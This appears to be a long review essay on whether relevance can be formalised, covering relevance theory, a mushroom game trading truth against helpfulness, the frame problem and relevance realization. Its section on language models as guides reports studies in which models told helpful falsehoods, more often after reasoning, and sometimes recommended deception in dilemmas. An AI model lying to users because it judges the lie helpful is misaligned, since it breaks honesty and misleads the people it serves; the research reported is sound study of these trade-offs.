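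Counting conclusions wouldn't give us a unit of effect either, because a single fact implies infinitely many. If the train leaves at 5:30, it also leaves after 5:00, after 5:01 and after every other earlier time. We would first have to decide which conclusions matter to Peter, which is much of what we wanted a theory of relevance to explain.

Without units for effect and effort, it is easy to fit the theory to results after the fact. We can suppose that Peter thought first of the custom of returning visits if he takes "They came to our party" as a yes, or of the broken window if he takes it as a no. Sperber and colleagues recognise this danger in their own recipe. A story may have an unintended twist that sends people looking for relevance elsewhere, and they accept that anyone who blames a failed experiment on such a twist needs independent, testable grounds. They also write that even a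 clumsy version of the recipe produces a tendency in the right direction, which a stricter version can make significant. This is a little worrying, because it is hard to tell a stricter version from one that somebody adjusted until it worked.

I don't think this makes the theory empty, because Sperber and colleagues predicted which groups would do better and could have been wrong. But they could not have predicted a figure of 57% rather than 45%, or said in advance whether a given rise in effect would outweigh a given rise in effort.

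Oaksford and Chater (1995), in *Information gain explains relevance which explains the selection task*, propose a measure that does have a unit. They argue that people prefer the cards they expect to remove the most uncertainty about the rule. Sperber and colleagues had already argued that the bachelor experiment counts against this. Oaksford and Chater's calculations imply that the "unmarried" card should be more informative when men are common among the volunteers. The story suggested that men were rare, yet 76% of students chose that card, compared with 31% who chose the corresponding "fair hair" card in the other version.

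Sperber and Wilson reply to the objection by arguing that relevance "need not be represented, let alone computed, in order to be achieved". A walker can keep to the less tiring of two paths without knowing how much energy either would take. Likewise, a listener may notice that a remark is very relevant or hardly relevant without assigning it a number. Sperber and colleagues add that evolution has probably shaped attention and memory so that what comes to mind easily tends to be worth thinking about, though they warn that this may fail in a fast-changing modern environment.

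This is a reasonable answer as a description of people, whose minds already put ideas in a useful order. It is much less help in building a system. To program "consider interpretations in order of ease, and stop when one is relevant enough", the builder has to supply the order and decide what counts as enough. She might build a system that achieves relevance without calculating it, as evolution presumably did, but the theory doesn't explain how to do that or provide a score for checking the result.

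### A probabilistic model

Unger and Buschmeier have tried to supply a score for relevance. In their example, Peter offers Mary coffee at six in the evening, and she replies, "I don't want to drink energizing drinks at this time of day." They wrote a program containing facts that Peter might use to interpret her reply, each with a probability. For instance, coffee has a 0.9 chance of counting as a drink that blocks tiredness, and fruit tea 0.01. They represent Peter's expectations of relevance as a list of questions about whether Mary would refuse each of eight drinks.

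To measure effect, they compare the probability of each refusal before and after the remark, using a version of the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ. If p is the probability before the remark and q the probability after it, each drink contributes

p · ln(p/q) − p + q

and the total is the score for that interpretation. The chance that Mary would refuse coffee rises from 0.40 to 0.92, which contributes 0.19. The chance that she would refuse fruit tea falls from 0.60 to 0.02, which contributes 1.46. All eight drinks together give 2.35.

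Peter asked about coffee, but fruit tea contributes nearly eight times as much to the score. This is a problem with the formula, which measures how far his probabilities move but not how much he cares about each question. He might be glad to learn that he can offer fruit tea instead, but nothing in the model represents that.

Unger and Buschmeier measure effort by counting the facts in the program. They first discard any interpretation that leaves some of Peter's questions unanswered. If two of the remaining interpretations have the same score, they keep the one with fewer facts, then accept the interpretation with the highest score. For example, if Peter only wants to know about drinks, adding facts about whether Mary is health-conscious leaves the score at 2.35, so they keep the shorter version. If he also wants to know whether she is health-conscious, the same facts raise the score to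 2.42, so they accept the longer version.

The model therefore uses effort only to break ties and never trades it against effect. An interpretation with even a slightly higher score beats a simpler one, however many facts it needs. The model also compares all the candidates and picks the best, while Sperber and Wilson's listener stops at the first one that is good enough. Unger and Buschmeier acknowledge this difference and describe their model as one in which people behave as if they were optimising.

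They do report one case in which extra facts lower the score. Adding a classification of drinks as hot or cold reduces it from 2.35 to 0.74, which they attribute to the additional processing. Their own figures suggest a different cause. One of the new facts is that a hot drink has a 0.6 chance of blocking tiredness, so in the model, Mary would probably refuse fruit tea as well. The probability of that refusal rises to 0.69 instead of falling to 0.02, and this change accounts for about nine-tenths of the drop in the score. Different extra facts could have raised it.

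The model also leaves out how a speaker judges what will be relevant to somebody else. Unger and Buschmeier have not yet compared its predictions with how people interpret such remarks. They chose every fact, probability, question and candidate interpretation by hand. They defend this by arguing, as Sperber and Wilson do, that scientists can study how people evaluate interpretations but not how they come up with them. But Peter has to come up with interpretations himself. He knows thousands of things about coffee, Mary and parties, and he has to think of the one that makes sense of her reply before he can evaluate anything.

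## How people trade truth against relevance in experiments

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, tested whether speakers aim at true statements, helpful ones, or some mixture. They gave speakers a fixed list of sentences, so that nobody had to think of something to say, and set in advance what each outcome was worth to the listener. The experiments in which strangers asked the time could not show which aim speakers had, because truth and helpfulness never conflicted in them. The exact time was always the truest answer, and giving it would not have upset anybody's plans.

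### The mushroom game

In the game, a guide helps a tourist pick mushrooms. Every mushroom has a colour and a pattern, each worth a fixed number of points, and its value is the sum of the two. The guide knows these numbers but the tourist doesn't. Before the tourist picks one mushroom from a patch of three, the guide can make one claim about what a feature is worth. There are six features and five possible values, from −2 to +2, so she can choose from 30 sentences, six of which are true.

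The game is a version of *signalling bandits*, which combines two older games. In a signalling game, as the philosopher David Lewis described it in 1969, a speaker sends a message to a listener, who has to pick the right action. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, each action has its own payoff, which the player doesn't know at first.

Lewis's game can't separate truth from helpfulness, because only one action earns points and a listener who knows the state of the world knows which one it is. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* with three simulated speakers. One was designed to give the listener accurate beliefs, another to get the listener to take the single best action, and the third to maximise the listener's average score. All three behaved identically in a Lewis game, but differently when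 the points were attached to features instead. The speaker designed to give accurate beliefs made only true statements, and the listener earned 0.54 points on average. The speaker designed to maximise the listener's score told the truth 36% of the time, and the listener earned 1.28.

The model of 2023 gives the guide a score for truthfulness and a score for relevance. Truthfulness is simple:

T(u) = +1 if statement u is true, −1 if it is false

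Relevance here means the payoff the tourist can expect after hearing the statement, which is narrower than Sperber and Wilson's sense of the word. To calculate it, we need to know how he chooses. The model assumes a *softmax* rule, under which better-looking mushrooms are more likely choices but not certain ones:

P(a | u) = exp(β · v(a, u)) / Σ_b exp(β · v(b, u))

R(u) = Σₐ P(a | u) · r(a)

Here v(a, u) is what the tourist thinks mushroom a is worth after hearing u, r(a) is what it is really worth, and exp(x) is the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The parameter β measures how consistently he follows his own estimates. At 0 he picks at random, and at very high values he always takes the mushroom that looks best to him. The guide's overall score for a statement mixes the two:

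U(u) = λ · R(u) + (1 − λ) · T(u)

The *truth-relevance weight* λ is 0 for a guide who cares only about truth and 1 for a guide who cares only about the tourist's payoff. The guide chooses by a softmax rule, so she usually picks a high-scoring statement, but not always the highest-scoring one.

Suppose green is worth +2, red 0 and blue −2, while spots are worth +1, a solid cap 0 and stripes −1. The patch has a red spotted mushroom (+1), a red solid one (0) and a blue striped one (−3). The tourist assumes that any feature the guide doesn't mention is worth 0, and his β is 1.

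| Statement | True? | Picks red spotted | Picks red solid | Picks blue striped | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Green is +2" | Yes | 33% | 33% | 33% | −0.67 |
| "Spots are +1" | Yes | 58% | 21% | 21% | −0.06 |
| "Blue is −2" | Yes | 47% | 47% | 6% | 0.28 |
| "Spots are +2" | No | 79% | 11% | 11% | 0.47 |

"Green is +2" doesn't help him, because the patch has no green mushroom and he still picks at random. "Blue is −2" is the most relevant true statement, because it keeps him away from the worst mushroom. But the exaggeration about spots helps him more than any true statement, because it makes him more likely to pick the best one.

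A guide who also cares about truth prefers the exaggeration only if λ is very high, above about 0.91. Compared with "blue is −2", the exaggeration gains 0.19 points of relevance and loses 2 points of truthfulness, so it scores higher only if 0.19λ is greater than 2(1 − λ).

A true statement can also do harm in this game. Suppose a different patch has a blue spotted mushroom (−1), a red solid one (0) and a green striped one (+1). A tourist who picks at random can expect 0 points. If he is told, truthfully, that spots are worth +1, he is more likely to pick the blue spotted mushroom and can expect −0.36 points. Good's theorem allows for this because it concerns only averages.

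The measure of truthfulness is rather crude because it ignores how close a false statement is to the truth. "Spots are +2" and "spots are −2" both score −1, although the first is much closer. A stranger who says "ten past three" at 3:08 would score the same as one who says "half past nine".

### What people did as guides

Sumers and colleagues ran two experiments. In the free-choice experiment, people playing the guide could use any of the 30 sentences. In the endorsement experiment, they judged particular sentences that were often helpful but false, or true but unhelpful, and moved a slider between saying the sentence and staying silent. The instructions stressed truthfulness, stressed relevance or favoured neither. Linglib's *Signaling Bandits*, which restates the model as computer code, lists the values of λ that best fit the answers:

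| Instructions | λ in free choice | λ in endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Stress truthfulness | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Neutral | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Stress relevance | 0.85 | 0.90 |

Sumers and colleagues conclude that people try to be both truthful and relevant when they can, and make a graded trade-off when the two conflict instead of always putting one first. No group of participants considered only truth or only relevance. Participants given neutral instructions were more willing to endorse a false statement the more helpful it was.

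The worked example illustrates what "graded" means. If the guide's own softmax parameter is 3, then with a λ of 0.35 she would say "blue is −2" about 40 times for every time she said "spots are +2". The ratio would fall to about 11 to 1 with a λ of 0.55, and to 3 to 2 with a λ of 0.85.

Under neutral instructions, λ was 0.55 in one experiment and 0.75 in the other, which is a little odd. The experiments offered different alternatives to a lie, but the formula can already allow for that, so it doesn't explain why λ itself should change. A guide with 30 sentences can often find a truth that helps, while a guide who must say one particular sentence or keep quiet may be able to help only by saying something false. If silence scores 0 for truthfulness and leaves the tourist to pick at random, "spots are +2" beats silence once λ exceeds about 0.47, but it beats "blue is −2" only once λ exceeds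 0.91. Perhaps λ differed because people find a lie easier to excuse when silence would leave somebody to pick a bad mushroom.

In the free-choice answers, guides also preferred to say positive things, which truth and relevance did not explain. Linglib allows for this with an optional penalty for negative statements. In the worked example, a guide with this preference might say "spots are +1", although "blue is −2" is equally true and would help the tourist more.

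### Whether the results refute relevance theory

Linglib's documentation concludes that people do trade truth against relevance. On its reading, relevance theory predicts a λ of 1 because the theory puts relevance before truthfulness, and the experiments falsify this prediction.

A relevance theorist's most direct answer is that relevance, in Sperber and Wilson's sense, depends on improving the tourist's picture of the world, not on his payoff. "Spots are +2" leads the tourist to the true conclusion that the red spotted mushroom is the best one here, but it also leaves him with a false belief about spots. Relevance theory has no rule for weighing the true conclusion against the false belief, so it doesn't predict a λ of 1 or any other value.

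In ordinary conversation, listeners don't take loose talk literally. The tourist in the model takes "+2" to mean exactly 2, so the guide can't exaggerate without deceiving him. Reluctance to exaggerate in this game is therefore weak evidence about how people feel about rounding the time. Sperber and Wilson also expect a speaker to be only as relevant as she is able *and willing* to be, so a guide who dislikes lying is consistent with their theory.

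Another answer is that truths tend to be more useful later. Suppose the tourist will visit both of the patches described above and remember what the guide told him. After "spots are +2" he can expect 0.47 points in the first patch but −0.68 in the second, a total of −0.21. After "blue is −2" he can expect 0.28 and 0.40, a total of 0.68. A guide with a λ of 1 would now tell the truth, purely because it gives the higher payoff. Sumers and colleagues found the same tendency in their 2021 simulations, where the payoff-minded speaker became more truthful when it considered a wider range of choices that the listener might face.

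People also take future choices into account. *How to talk so AI will learn* (2022) reports an experiment in which participants again played mushroom guides, but could see each tourist's itinerary. Every tourist was about to visit a patch that the guide could see, and some would then visit one or three patches that the guide couldn't see. Guides preferred to tell tourists with only one stop which mushroom to pick, and to tell the others what features were worth. The longer the itinerary, the better the guides' statements worked in other patches. So a guide who refuses to exaggerate to a tourist with one stop may just be following a habit that helps listeners in ordinary life, where they remember what people tell them.

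A speaker may also tell the truth to protect her reputation. *Relevance Is Socially Rewarded, But Not at the Price of Accuracy* (Altay and Mercier, 2020) reports two online experiments with 801 participants, which found that people think better of a source for being relevant, but not if it sacrifices accuracy. If listeners think less of an inaccurate source however relevant it is, a speaker has a selfish reason to be truthful, which would show up in λ as a concern for truth.

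These answers seem to save relevance theory from this particular refutation. The experiments do count equally against the simpler views that speakers care only about the listener's next decision or only about saying something true. But the relevance theorist's defence makes the theory hard to test. If false conclusions subtract an unknown amount from relevance, and the speaker's willingness can account for whatever remains, then almost any value of λ would fit the theory. Sumers and colleagues' model at least gives a number that could turn out to be wrong.

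Other formal measures of relevance have gaps too. *Quantifying Epistemic Relevance* tests a measure of how much an answer informs the listener, given what he believed before, and acknowledges that the measure does not capture some intuitive judgements of relevance. For instance, the paper suggests that people might rate an answer from a credible speaker as highly relevant even when it tells them little. The mushroom model does not represent credibility, since the tourist believes whatever he hears.

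### Language models as guides

Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, gave the same game to seven language models, all of them now several generations old. They called truthfulness "honesty" and relevance "helpfulness". Each model answered either directly or after reasoning step by step, and Liu and colleagues fitted λ to its choices among the 30 sentences:

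| Model | λ, direct answer | λ, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Mixtral | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Mixtral Instruct | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.32 | 0.35 |

The statistical evidence for a rise was extremely strong for both Llama models, Mixtral Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Most models told more falsehoods after reasoning, and far more of those falsehoods were helpful. Part of the explanation is that a model that works out what the tourist will do next has a better chance of finding a sentence that helps him. Liu and colleagues read the reasoning of the Llama and Mixtral models and found that it concentrated on helpfulness. But the models didn't need to lie to help, since GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo were always truthful and still generally helpful.

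The λ values in the table are also easy to misread. Liu and colleagues found that Llama 2 Chat, the version of Llama 2 trained with RLHF, gave both more truthful and more helpful answers than the original, yet its λ was higher (0.68 compared with 0.56). λ measures the balance between the two aims in the fitted formula, so a model can become more truthful while its λ moves towards helpfulness.

In the endorsement version, the models chose between saying a sentence and staying silent, because Liu and colleagues doubted that models could use a slider sensibly. When GPT-4 Turbo reasoned under neutral instructions, it refused to say anything false, however helpful. When told to care only about helpfulness, it accepted some falsehoods, and did so more often the more helpful they were, much as people do under neutral instructions. Reasoning made GPT-4 Turbo more honest in this version, so reasoning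 did not always favour helpful falsehoods, even within one study.

Instructions worked less well on other models, and Mixtral Instruct became less truthful when told to be honest. Liu and colleagues also changed the game's cover story, replacing the mushrooms with houses in a new town or dishes in a restaurant but keeping the structure the same. The GPT models then gave almost all the weight to honesty when they answered directly.

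### Reasoning in moral dilemmas

More recently, *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning makes models more honest. The study gave models dilemmas in which honesty would leave the user worse off. In one, a manager praises the user for an analysis that a teammate produced, and correcting the mistake means losing a raise of anywhere from $1,000 to $100,000. The model has to recommend either giving the teammate credit or accepting the praise. The study covered Gemma, Qwen and Olmo models of several sizes, as well as Gemini 3 Flash.

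When the models answered at once, they recommended honesty about 80% of the time, though less often when there was more to lose by being honest. They were significantly more likely to recommend honesty if they reasoned first, and generally more likely the more sentences they wrote. Yuan and colleagues contrast this with earlier research in which people became less honest when they had time to deliberate.

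The written reasoning did not fully explain the effect. Yuan and colleagues cut off each piece of reasoning before it revealed the decision and asked a second model to guess the outcome. The second model was right about 97% of the time when the final recommendation was honest, but only about 53% of the time when it was deceptive, which is close to chance. Deceptive answers also flipped much more often than honest ones when the researchers paraphrased the question, sampled a new answer or added random noise to the model's internal activity. The researchers suggest that honest answers occupy a larger region of the model's internal states, so that a model that reasons for longer tends to end up there.

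This does not contradict the mushroom results, because the lies in the two tasks affect people differently. The guide's lie helps the person who hears it and harms nobody. In the dilemma about the analysis, the deception benefits the user, harms a teammate and misleads the manager. Working through the consequences therefore gives a guide a reason to exaggerate, but draws an adviser's attention to the harm to the teammate. The difference in results could also come from the models, which are about two years of development apart and were trained differently. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give the same current models both tasks, with lies that help the listener in one version and harm the listener in another.

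In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested an intermediate case, the white lie. A speaker has to tell a friend what she thought of his cake, which she privately rates from one to five stars. She can choose from eight descriptions, such as "amazing" or "not amazing". The formula resembles that of the mushroom game, but it weighs informing him against making him feel good, and adds a third term for how the speaker wants to come across. People who tried to be both kind and informative tended to describe a bad cake indirectly, as "not amazing". Among models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the versions that reasoned before answering gave more weight to informing the friend and less to his feelings.

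*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) used an older game from economics, in which an adviser knows a number and wants the listener to act on a slightly higher one. Crawford and Sobel showed that in equilibrium such an adviser can only name a range that contains the number. Without guidance, the eight models tested instead announced the true number plus their own bias. Under the mushroom formula, every such message counts as false, yet a listener who knows the bias can subtract it and recover the true number. When the researchers told the models how many ranges to use, the models that reasoned worked out the correct ranges and the others never did.

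The same study shows that fitted numbers like λ can mislead. The statistical analysis that the researchers had specified in advance sorted the models into the wrong types with great confidence, and they discovered the mistake only by scoring the raw answers directly. In the mushroom game, likewise, the number of false statements a model makes is at least as informative as its λ.

### Where the payoffs come from

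The mushroom game has probably produced the closest thing so far to a formula for useful speech. The formula scores every sentence and predicts how often people will say it. But the experimenters had to supply much of what it needed. They set a value for each feature, made the values additive, and told the guide all of them. They also limited her to 30 sentences and assumed a rule for how the tourist chooses.

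Changing these assumptions can change which statement counts as most useful. If the tourist follows his estimates more consistently, with a β of 3 instead of 1, "spots are +1" becomes the most relevant truth in the worked example, scoring 0.77 against 0.50 for "blue is −2". A guide who knows the value of every mushroom will still give him the wrong advice if she misjudges how he chooses.

The value of λ also depends on the units. The formula adds payoff points to truthfulness points, and nothing in the game fixes how many mushroom points a true statement is worth. If the experimenters had counted each mushroom point as ten, and the tourist had behaved as before, the λ needed to prefer "spots are +2" to "blue is −2" would have fallen from 0.91 to 0.51. A λ of 0.55 therefore doesn't show that people care slightly more about helping than about truth, because it has meaning only relative to this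 game's scale, and a doctor deciding how frankly to describe a patient's chances has no such scale.

Even within the game, changing only the instructions moved λ from 0.35 to 0.85 in free choice and from 0.15 to 0.90 in endorsement, so λ is not a fixed trait of the speaker. This is reasonable, since a person giving evidence in court should weigh truth differently from a person calming a frightened child. But people outside the laboratory usually get no such instructions, so to predict what someone will say, we would need to know how she thinks she is supposed to weigh truth against relevance.

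## How a mind finds what is relevant without checking everything

The guides in the mushroom game had 30 sentences to choose from, so they could have considered every one before speaking. Outside the laboratory, speakers have no such list and must find what is relevant without checking everything. AI researchers met a narrow version of this problem in the 1960s, when they tried to describe actions in logic.

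### The frame problem in logic

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes wanted a program to deduce what would happen if it performed an action. In 1969 they pointed out that it would need information about what the action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes. This is the original *frame problem*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules: a thing has the colour you paint it, and it is in the place you move it to. Suppose you paint a chair blue and then move it to the garden. It should obviously end up blue and in the garden, but the program can deduce only that it is in the garden, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving a chair changes its colour.

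The programmer could add a rule that moving things doesn't change their colour, and another that painting things doesn't move them. But most actions leave most properties unchanged, so M actions and N properties require almost M × N extra rules. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that is nearly 100,000 rules stating obvious facts.

Logicians wanted to replace all of these with one assumption, that things stay as they were unless there is evidence otherwise. They call this the *common sense law of inertia*. It is difficult to express in classical logic, where a new premise can never remove an old conclusion. But if you learn that somebody moved the chair into a vat of green paint, you have to withdraw the conclusion that it is still blue.

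Researchers developed logics that let a program withdraw conclusions, but some early attempts gave strange results. In an example from 1987, somebody loads a gun, waits and then fires it at a man. A program that assumes as few changes as possible can't conclude that he dies, because there are no more changes if the gun becomes unloaded during the wait and he survives.

One later solution, due to Raymond Reiter, gives each property a single rule that covers everything that can change it. For the chair, the rule might be:

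blue after the action ⇔ the action paints it blue, or it was blue before and the action doesn't paint it another colour

Reiter's method takes about 1,000 rules instead of nearly 100,000, and the encyclopedia describes the technical problem as "more-or-less solved". But the method requires someone to already know which actions can change a chair's colour, and this rule omits the vat of paint.

The law of inertia, that most actions leave most things unchanged, also depends on how we describe the world. The philosopher Jerry Fodor invented the "fridgeon", which is any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. When he switches it off, every particle stops being a fridgeon, so the law no longer holds. In *Frame Problems, Emotions and Axiological Projectivism*, Seager reports Hayes's irritated reply that AI researchers were looking for a notation, and that there are plenty of practical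 reasons to prefer ordinary categories. Seager answers that Hayes has already picked out the sensible categories himself and only has to give them to the machine. This seems fair, since the machine would still need some way to pick them out in an unfamiliar setting.

### Robots that ignore too little or too much

Philosophers use the term "frame problem" more broadly, for the relevance problem as a whole. Daniel Dennett explained it with a story about robots, retold in *Framing the predictive mind* (Reynolds, 2024). A robot learns that its energy supply is on a wagon in a room with a bomb. It pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too, and explodes. The robot knew where the bomb was but hadn't worked out that moving the wagon would move the bomb.

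Dennett's engineers then build a robot that deduces the side effects of its actions. The bomb goes off just after the robot has proved that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. They build another that can tell relevant side effects from irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant side effects to a list of things to ignore, until that bomb goes off too.

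A robot can save time by updating only the facts that its action directly concerns. The computer scientist Drew McDermott called this the "sleeping dog" strategy, because the robot leaves its record of everything else alone. If it takes a cup out of a cupboard, it records that the cup has moved and doesn't check the temperature of the room. If there was a spoon in the cup, the robot will now be wrong about where the spoon is, which may or may not matter. Which consequences matter depends on the robot's task. Being able to fill the cup matters if it is making tea, and being able to reach the shelf where the cup stood matters if it is cleaning the cupboard.

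The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected that a robot given rules for each kind of task would still have to recognise which situation it was in. To do so, it would need to pick out the relevant features, but which features are relevant depends on a wider situation, which it would also have to recognise.

Fodor thought the problem was deep because any belief may turn out to bear on any other. Suppose Anna is wondering whether she will get a seat on the train. Football seems irrelevant until she remembers that a cup final is being played in town and the trains will be full of supporters. A rule of ignoring football when thinking about trains would usually work, but it would fail today. Fodor compared this to science, where nobody can say in advance which facts will bear on a theory. He concluded that the problem was a fundamental barrier to explaining this kind of thinking as computation.

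A mind may not have to check everything to find what is relevant. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, among billions, in a fraction of a second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the hard part is working out that bananas and mandolins are worth looking up. This is a good reply if memory, like a search engine, needs somebody to type in keywords. But when Anna smells smoke and thinks of the pan she left on the stove, she doesn't seem to choose any keywords. The smell itself brings the pan to mind, and we would then have to explain why so many of the connections in her memory are useful.

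People also make mistakes, as McDermott pointed out, so a theory of human thought doesn't need to describe a perfect method. Seager gives the example of a man cleaning a petrol tanker. He filled it with water to force out the flammable vapour, then lit a cigarette lighter to see how high the water had risen. He presumably knew enough to see that this was a bad idea. Fodor accepted that people stop thinking early, but argued that this doesn't explain where they stop. A mind that considers only some of its beliefs still has to consider the right ones most of the time.

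Seager favours Ronald de Sousa's suggestion that we rely heavily on emotions to pick out what is relevant. Someone afraid of a growling dog attends to it without first comparing it with everything else in the room. This is plausible for threats and temptations, although fear didn't stop the man with the lighter. It is less clear what emotion would direct an accountant to the one wrong figure in a column.

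### Relevance realization

Vervaeke, Lillicrap and Richards (2012), in *Relevance Realization and the Emerging Framework in Cognitive Science*, argue that this problem runs through all of cognitive science. Seager lists five places where they find it, including conversation, sorting things into categories, and rationality. Being rational, for instance, can't mean drawing all of the infinitely many conclusions that follow from a statement. Vervaeke and his colleagues call the ability to find the ones that matter *relevance realization*.

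Vervaeke does not try to define relevance itself. According to a listener's notes on *Ep. 30* of his lecture series *Awakening from the Meaning Crisis*, he argues that science works by generalising about categories whose members resemble each other. Chemists can study gold because what they learn from one piece applies to the next. Relevant things don't resemble each other in this way. A cup final, a nut allergy and a smell of smoke can all be relevant to someone, but they have nothing useful in common. Vervaeke concludes that there can't be a scientific theory of relevance, though there can be one of how minds realize it.

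*Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl, Vervaeke and colleagues, 2024) compares relevance to biological fitness. No trait makes an animal fit in every environment. Thick fur, for example, helps in the Arctic but is a burden in the desert. Biologists can still explain how animals come to fit their environments. Similarly, the paper's theory describes a process that produces relevance without specifying what relevant things have in common.

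In finding what is relevant, a mind continually balances opposed pressures. The most general opposition is between *efficiency*, which means using little time and energy, and *resilience*, which means coping when circumstances change. Jaeger and colleagues place three others under it: general methods against specialised ones, exploiting what has worked against exploring alternatives, and focusing on one thing against diversifying. Notes on *Ep. 31* of the lectures explain the first of these three: a general-purpose tool is efficient because it is in constant use, while a specialised one is mostly idle but helps when the general one fails. Vervaeke doesn't claim that this list is complete.

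Suppose Anna is about to leave for work and can't find her keys. She usually leaves them in the hall, so she looks there first, exploiting what has worked before. She could retrace her steps, which works for almost any lost object, or check yesterday's coat, which works only for things she keeps in her pockets. At first she concentrates on the search and ignores the clock. As she keeps failing, the pressure to explore grows, so she tries the kitchen and begins to notice other things, including the time. She then remembers that her neighbour has a spare key. The hall and the kitchen no longer matter, because all she needs is a way to lock the door.

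The account predicts, roughly, that people search more widely after repeated failure, and that someone who only exploited or only explored would cope badly. The first would keep searching the hall, while the second would move from room to room without searching any of them properly. These predictions are sensible, but many other theories would make them too.

We can calculate part of the balance. Suppose Anna thinks there is an 80% chance that the keys are in the hall and a 20% chance that they are in the kitchen. If they are in the room she is searching, each minute gives her a 50% chance of finding them. After two fruitless minutes in the hall, the chance that they are there has dropped to 50%, so the kitchen is now an equally good place to search. But like the value of information, this calculation covers only the options that somebody has listed, and the neighbour isn't one of them. The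 theory has to explain why the spare key is relevant, but it accounts only for Anna's attention widening, not for why it reached the neighbour instead of the curtains.

The theory also leaves open how strong each pressure is, how Anna can tell that her search is going badly, and when she should switch. Relevance theory had the same problem with effect and effort, which have no common unit. Another gap, which Jaeger and colleagues acknowledge, is that this account takes a person's goals for granted.

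### The argument that no algorithm could do it

Jaeger and colleagues nevertheless argue that relevance realization is "beyond formalization". Their argument has three main premises:

1. Nobody can list beforehand all the features of a situation that might turn out to be relevant.
2. Heuristics, the rules of thumb that let a limited mind skip most of a search, work only on a problem that somebody has already framed. There has to be a goal, a set of possible actions, and a way to tell which past problems this one resembles.
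3. If a mind framed its problems by looking for the best frame, it would first have to frame that search, and then frame the framing, without end.

"Naturalizing Relevance Realization" concludes that no algorithm can completely capture how living things realize relevance, and that thinking is therefore not, at heart, computation.

The first premise is hard to deny, since nobody could write down every fact that might matter to Anna this morning. But a program doesn't need a list of everything it will deal with. A few rules of grammar generate more sentences than anyone could write down, and a program can use them to analyse new sentences. Nor does a program need a property that all the cases share. Programs recognise chairs in photographs fairly well, although nobody has found a definition that covers every chair. Jaeger and colleagues could answer that grammar fixes in advance what counts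 as a sentence, while nothing fixes what counts as a relevant feature. This is a real difference, but their argument then relies on the claim that a program can never go beyond the categories its programmer gave it. They say this is true even of programs that learn, which a critic would dispute.

The second premise is right about the rules of thumb that we choose. Anna can't apply "look where you last had it" until she realises that she has lost something. But an organism can follow some rules without choosing them. A bacterium swims towards sugar because it has evolved receptors for sugar, and it doesn't first have to classify its situation as a search for food.

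This suggests a way to stop the regress in the third premise. A mind could start with frames it inherited or learned, and change them when they stop working, without searching for the best one. The premise shows that a mind can't optimise everything, including its own framing, but it doesn't rule out an algorithm that revises its frames by trial and error. Jaeger and colleagues themselves describe relevance realization as an adaptive process much like natural selection, and biologists often run simple versions of natural selection on computers.

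In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system with explicit rules and enough arithmetic leaves some true statements of arithmetic unproved. Jaeger and colleagues support their conclusion by analogy, arguing that if we can't completely formalise mathematics, we shouldn't expect to formalise the world. This is a reasonable warning against overconfidence, but it isn't evidence about relevance. Gödel's theorem concerns what can be proved from fixed axioms, and choosing which fact to tell a stranger is not a proof. The theorem also applies to truth, so it can't explain why usefulness is harder to formalise than truth.

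The step from "there is no complete theory of relevance" to "thinking is not computation" is even weaker. Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can determine, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop. So no complete method exists for predicting what programs do, yet every program is computational. Human minds might likewise run on algorithms that no single theory could cover.

Jaeger and colleagues also concede that an algorithm can simulate relevance realization, at least superficially. They distinguish simulating a process from being that process, and say that people who think the brain is a computer mistake a map for the territory. The distinction matters for a storm, since a simulated one doesn't get anyone wet, but a simulated calculation gives the same answer as a real one, and choosing information for somebody is much more like a calculation. If a program reminded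 Anna about the spare key, she would get to work on time whether or not it had truly realized relevance. Jaeger and colleagues think a simulation will always miss something, but they don't name a task on which we could see it fail.

Part of their case rests on a separate claim, that only living things have goals of their own, because living things must work to stay alive. They argue that nothing can be relevant to a machine without such goals. This may be true, but the facts Anna needs have to be relevant to her, and a timetable is useful to her even though it has no goals.

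These objections do not rule out a narrower claim, that nobody is likely to find one formula that picks out the relevant facts in every situation. This claim still matters to anyone who hopes to formalise usefulness, although it sets no limit on how well a machine could do in practice.

### Relevance as prediction

Some researchers think the balancing process can be described mathematically after all. According to *predictive processing*, the brain constantly predicts the signals it will receive from the senses and corrects itself when it is wrong. The difference between the predicted and actual signals is the *prediction error*. The size of the correction depends on *precision*, which is how reliable the brain expects a signal to be. *Metacognitive Feelings* gives the example of a driver who can trust her eyes on a clear day, but on a foggy night should rely more on her memory of where the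 road bends.

In the simplest version, where both sources have errors that follow a bell curve, the correction is:

new estimate = old estimate + w × prediction error

w = precision of the signal / (precision of the signal + precision of the old estimate)

Suppose she remembers a bend of 20 degrees and now sees one of 30. If her eyes are nine times as precise as her memory, w, the weight on what she sees, is 0.9 and her new estimate is 29 degrees. If fog makes her eyes only a quarter as precise as her memory, w falls to 0.2 and her estimate is 22 degrees.

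Defenders of the theory use these parts to explain relevance. The driver's prior probabilities exclude most possibilities before she thinks of them, so she doesn't wonder whether the road has become a canal. She notices unexpected things through prediction errors, and precision determines which of those errors she takes seriously. A related theory, *active inference*, adds that living things choose actions that keep them in the states they expect to be in. A fish out of water is far from the state it expects, so it flaps until it is back in the pond. In an interview transcribed in Petersonsphere's *Exploring the Mind*, Vervaeke combines this approach with his own and treats anticipation and relevance realization as two interlocking parts of general intelligence.

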